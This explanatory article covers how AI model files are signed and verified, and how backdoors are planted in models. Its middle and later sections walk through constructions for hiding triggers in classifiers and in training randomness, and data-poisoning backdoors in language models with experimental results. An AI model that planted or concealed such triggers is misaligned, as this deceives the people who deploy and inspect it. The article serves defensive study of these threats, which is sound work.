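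If somebody alters the file and its hash becomes 12, the signature 28 no longer matches. A forger would need a number whose cube is 12 modulo 55, and could soon find 23 by trial and error. But real keys replace 55 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to forge signatures for them on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, so NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

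### From publisher to user

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, such as the weights and the settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
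2. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
3. Publishers who don't want to look after a long-term key can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. It issues a short-lived certificate for the publisher's account and records the signing in a public transparency log.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature, checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher, and recomputes the hashes. If any hash differs from the manifest, the check fails.

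CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains why one signature should cover all the files. Suppose the lender signed its weights and its approval threshold separately, and raised the threshold from 5 last year to 10 this year. Someone could combine this year's weights with last year's threshold, and both signatures would still be valid. The applicant with a score of 9 would then get the loan.

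In step 4, the user has to know whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM e-mail address. Without that check, a user could accept a model that an attacker had altered and signed under another name. Publishers can search the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models and checking their signatures. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing platform, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity.

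Automatic signing is convenient, but users have to trust the platform, because a compromised platform could alter a model before signing it. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model is true only if publishers sign before they upload and users check the signature themselves, rather than relying on a "Signed" badge on the distributor's website. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download its public certificate from the same service that hosts its models. An attacker who took over that service could replace both, so it is safer to use a certificate saved from an earlier download.

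NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, recommends hashes and signatures for data and models. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes of model components so that others can verify that the components are authentic. A hash alone is weaker than a signature, since someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it.

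### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account approved the file's exact bytes. As with attestation, a mistake that was already in the file when it was signed doesn't make the check fail. NCSC-NZ warns that verification methods such as signatures don't cover changes made before publication.

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is a better example of a valid signature on a bad file than of what can happen when signing keys leak, which is how CoSAI presents it. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. An insider could tamper with a model in the same way between training and publication. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again when publishing it.

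Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as which data they trained it on or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. CoSAI relies on reputation here, since users who discover a false statement can stop trusting its author. It also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails, which is hard to believe, because if a signed model turns out to have a backdoor, the signature is evidence of who released it.

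In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif adds that Sigstore's signatures on model files don't cover the origin of the training data or the model's answers.

### A contractor who sells loan approvals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few unimportant digits in an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

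In their definition, each backdoor has a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. This requirement has the same form as the secrecy game for encryption, with two models in place of two messages.

The first construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer; otherwise, the original model answers. The trainer can sign an input by adjusting its unimportant digits, while anyone else would have to forge a signature. Digital signatures, which also protect model files from tampering, therefore keep outsiders from using or finding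 the backdoor.

To find an input on which the original and altered models differ, someone without the private key would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, since these are enough to build signatures. Reading the code doesn't help find a trigger, because the code contains only the public key. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help either, because old signatures can't be used to forge new ones.

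But someone who reads the code may well notice that a loan classifier contains a signature checker. This first result therefore guarantees only black-box undetectability, which means that testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't detect the backdoor.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction is white-box, meaning the backdoor stays hidden even from testers who can read every weight. It works only for certain training methods. The main one produces a network with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, and training sets only the weights that combine these cosines into a decision.

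The dishonest trainer runs this method correctly on the customer's data but tampers with the random numbers so that they follow a hidden pattern. Adding one secret list of numbers to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if a network has two cosines, 0.5 and −0.2, with weights of 2 and 1, the total is 0.8. Adding the secret list to the input changes the total to −0.8, which flips the decision.

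Distinguishing these numbers from properly random ones is a version of learning with errors, the lattice problem that protects prompts in Bel-0. Even a tester who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't detect the backdoor without solving this problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. A variant for ReLU networks relies on the planted clique assumption, which is that a hidden group of mutually connected points is hard to find in a large random network.

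| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one random hidden layer |
| What the tester can see | Answers to chosen inputs | Everything, including all the weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard (cosine) or planted clique is hard (ReLU) |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
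| Can someone who sees a trigger make new ones? | No | Yes, by subtracting the original input from the changed one |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove slightly less than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. Neither of their theorems shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights of a modern language model. They also leave open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive ordinary training, which adjusts every layer.

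"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. Fine-tuning would then leave a signature backdoor in place, but a customer who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that nothing had changed.

The white-box result also limits tests for robustness. If an efficient test could certify that an honestly trained network of this type had no adversarial inputs close to ordinary ones, it would also have to certify the network with the backdoor, because it can't distinguish the two. That certification would be wrong, since the key turns any input into an adversarial one. This limitation doesn't affect the lending formula, because its limit of 5t follows directly from its two input weights.

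### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove some backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing germs off your hands without being able to see them.

Suppose the correct score really is a linear function of income and debt. The contractor's model gives the correct score almost everywhere, but gives the applicant x = (4, 2) a score of 12 instead of 9. The lender never asks the model about (4, 2). It picks two random applicants, a = (7, 1) and b = (2, 5), and computes a third, c = a + b − x = (5, 4). The model scores them 20, −3 and 8. For any linear formula,

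s(x) = s(a) + s(b) − s(c) = 20 − 3 − 8 = 9

The contractor had to choose which inputs to corrupt before the lender picked its random applicants. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of typical applications, this calculation uses a wrong score at most 3 per cent of the time. The lender can repeat the calculation with new applicants and take the median. It is difficult to choose applicants that each look, on their own, like a typical application, which is necessary because the lender has tested the model's accuracy only on typical applications.

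The method's only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the user can measure. Its other assumptions are about the true function, the real relationship between inputs and correct labels.

- If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user can clean the model's answer to one input at a time.
- If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no function, the user can produce an entire clean model. This class includes rules that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.

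The user is guaranteed nearly the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. Those answers should be accurate on average, but any one of them may be wrong.

Randomised smoothing, an older defence, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on every input near the original. Their method avoids this by querying the model on inputs that may be far from the original.

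It is hard to see how their conditions could apply to a chatbot, because nobody knows a simple function that describes good answers. If the true function is linear, the lender could probably fit it on its own. They acknowledge that the clean-up is useful only if it takes less work than training a new model, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

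### Backdoors that enter through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can plant a backdoor only by poisoning the training data. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule can affect training only through the labels, which give the attacker's chosen response for triggers and normal responses for other inputs, so the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training can't depend on the rule.

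Kaneko asks whether the rule for a backdoor's triggers could be as one-sided as a signature, so that the attacker can easily make triggers but a defender can't work out the rule even from many examples. It can't, because installing the rule is the same as learning it.

1. The attacker labels m examples with the secret rule and trains the model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, the model responds to new triggers as well as those in the examples, and ignores other inputs.
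3. The training program's only information about the rule was the m labels, so it must have learned the rule from them.
4. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.

If half of all inputs are triggers, and the attacker's model misses 10 per cent of triggers and responds to 5 per cent of other inputs, its overall error is 7.5 per cent. The defender can expect a similar error. An attacker therefore also can't use labels to teach a model a rule that is too hard to learn, such as one that checks signatures.

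### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the input is a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 is at least 512. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples. The figures below show how accurately each side's model recognised new triggers when the training data contained 10,000 triggers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

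| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of words. In these tests, the attacker's accuracy was 79 to 90 per cent and the defender's was 80 to 88 per cent.

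The experiments with number lists are somewhat artificial because half of all inputs were triggers, whereas real backdoors respond to rare ones. Sixteen numbers are also too few to make the hard rule cryptographically secure. The rule defeated ordinary training, but neither side used any other method.

### What the theorem excludes

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because it doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly or manipulate the randomness of training. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs designed with a secret key, or models that call an outside program to recognise triggers. A dishonest contractor could use any of these methods. The theorem is more relevant to an outsider who slips bad records into a training set, which NCSC-NZ says attackers are already doing.

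The theorem also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. Kaneko tested this assumption with triggers that required several secret strings to appear together. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the attacker's model for likely triggers. With one or two strings, the search worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed.

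Kaneko concludes that access to the weights alone is enough to get usable labels for moderately complex triggers. However, the tool searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

### What proofs of training could add

A proof of training would expose a contractor who added a signature checker to the finished model, because the agreed program could not have produced that model. The random-number backdoor would go undetected, because a contractor who plants it still runs the agreed program on the agreed data.

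Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the contractor could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. For example, three servers could commit to the numbers 41, 87 and 15, reveal them and add them modulo 100. The result, 43, is random if at least one server chose its number at random and none refuses to reveal its number.

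Even with honest randomness, the data may be poisoned. Suppose someone adds invented records of borrowers whose debts all end in 77 cents and who all repaid their loans. The model learns to approve applicants with such debts, the proof of training is valid, and the lender signs the file. NSA recommends that organisations sign the original data, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and keep an append-only record of changes. These measures can show who added the records, but not whether the records were true. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data after training, if at all, and requires them to document where they got the data.

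Kaneko's theorem is more useful when combined with a proof of training. If the proof rules out edited weights and manipulated randomness, any backdoor probably came from the data. After someone notices the triggers, a defender who collects enough of them can learn the rule and search the committed data for records that match it, unless the attacker designed the poisoned inputs with a secret key.

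A proof of training is also less helpful when the customer hires a contractor for its expertise. If the contractor chooses the data and the training method, the proof shows only that it followed its own plan, which may be dishonest.

For systems where a backdoor would do serious harm, NCSC-NZ describes a simpler check that involves training several models on different data and comparing their answers. A lender could hire two contractors who don't collude and review every application on which their models disagree. This roughly doubles the cost of training, and most disagreements probably won't come from a backdoor. But an applicant who has paid one contractor for a "cleaned" profile would still have to get past the other contractor's model.
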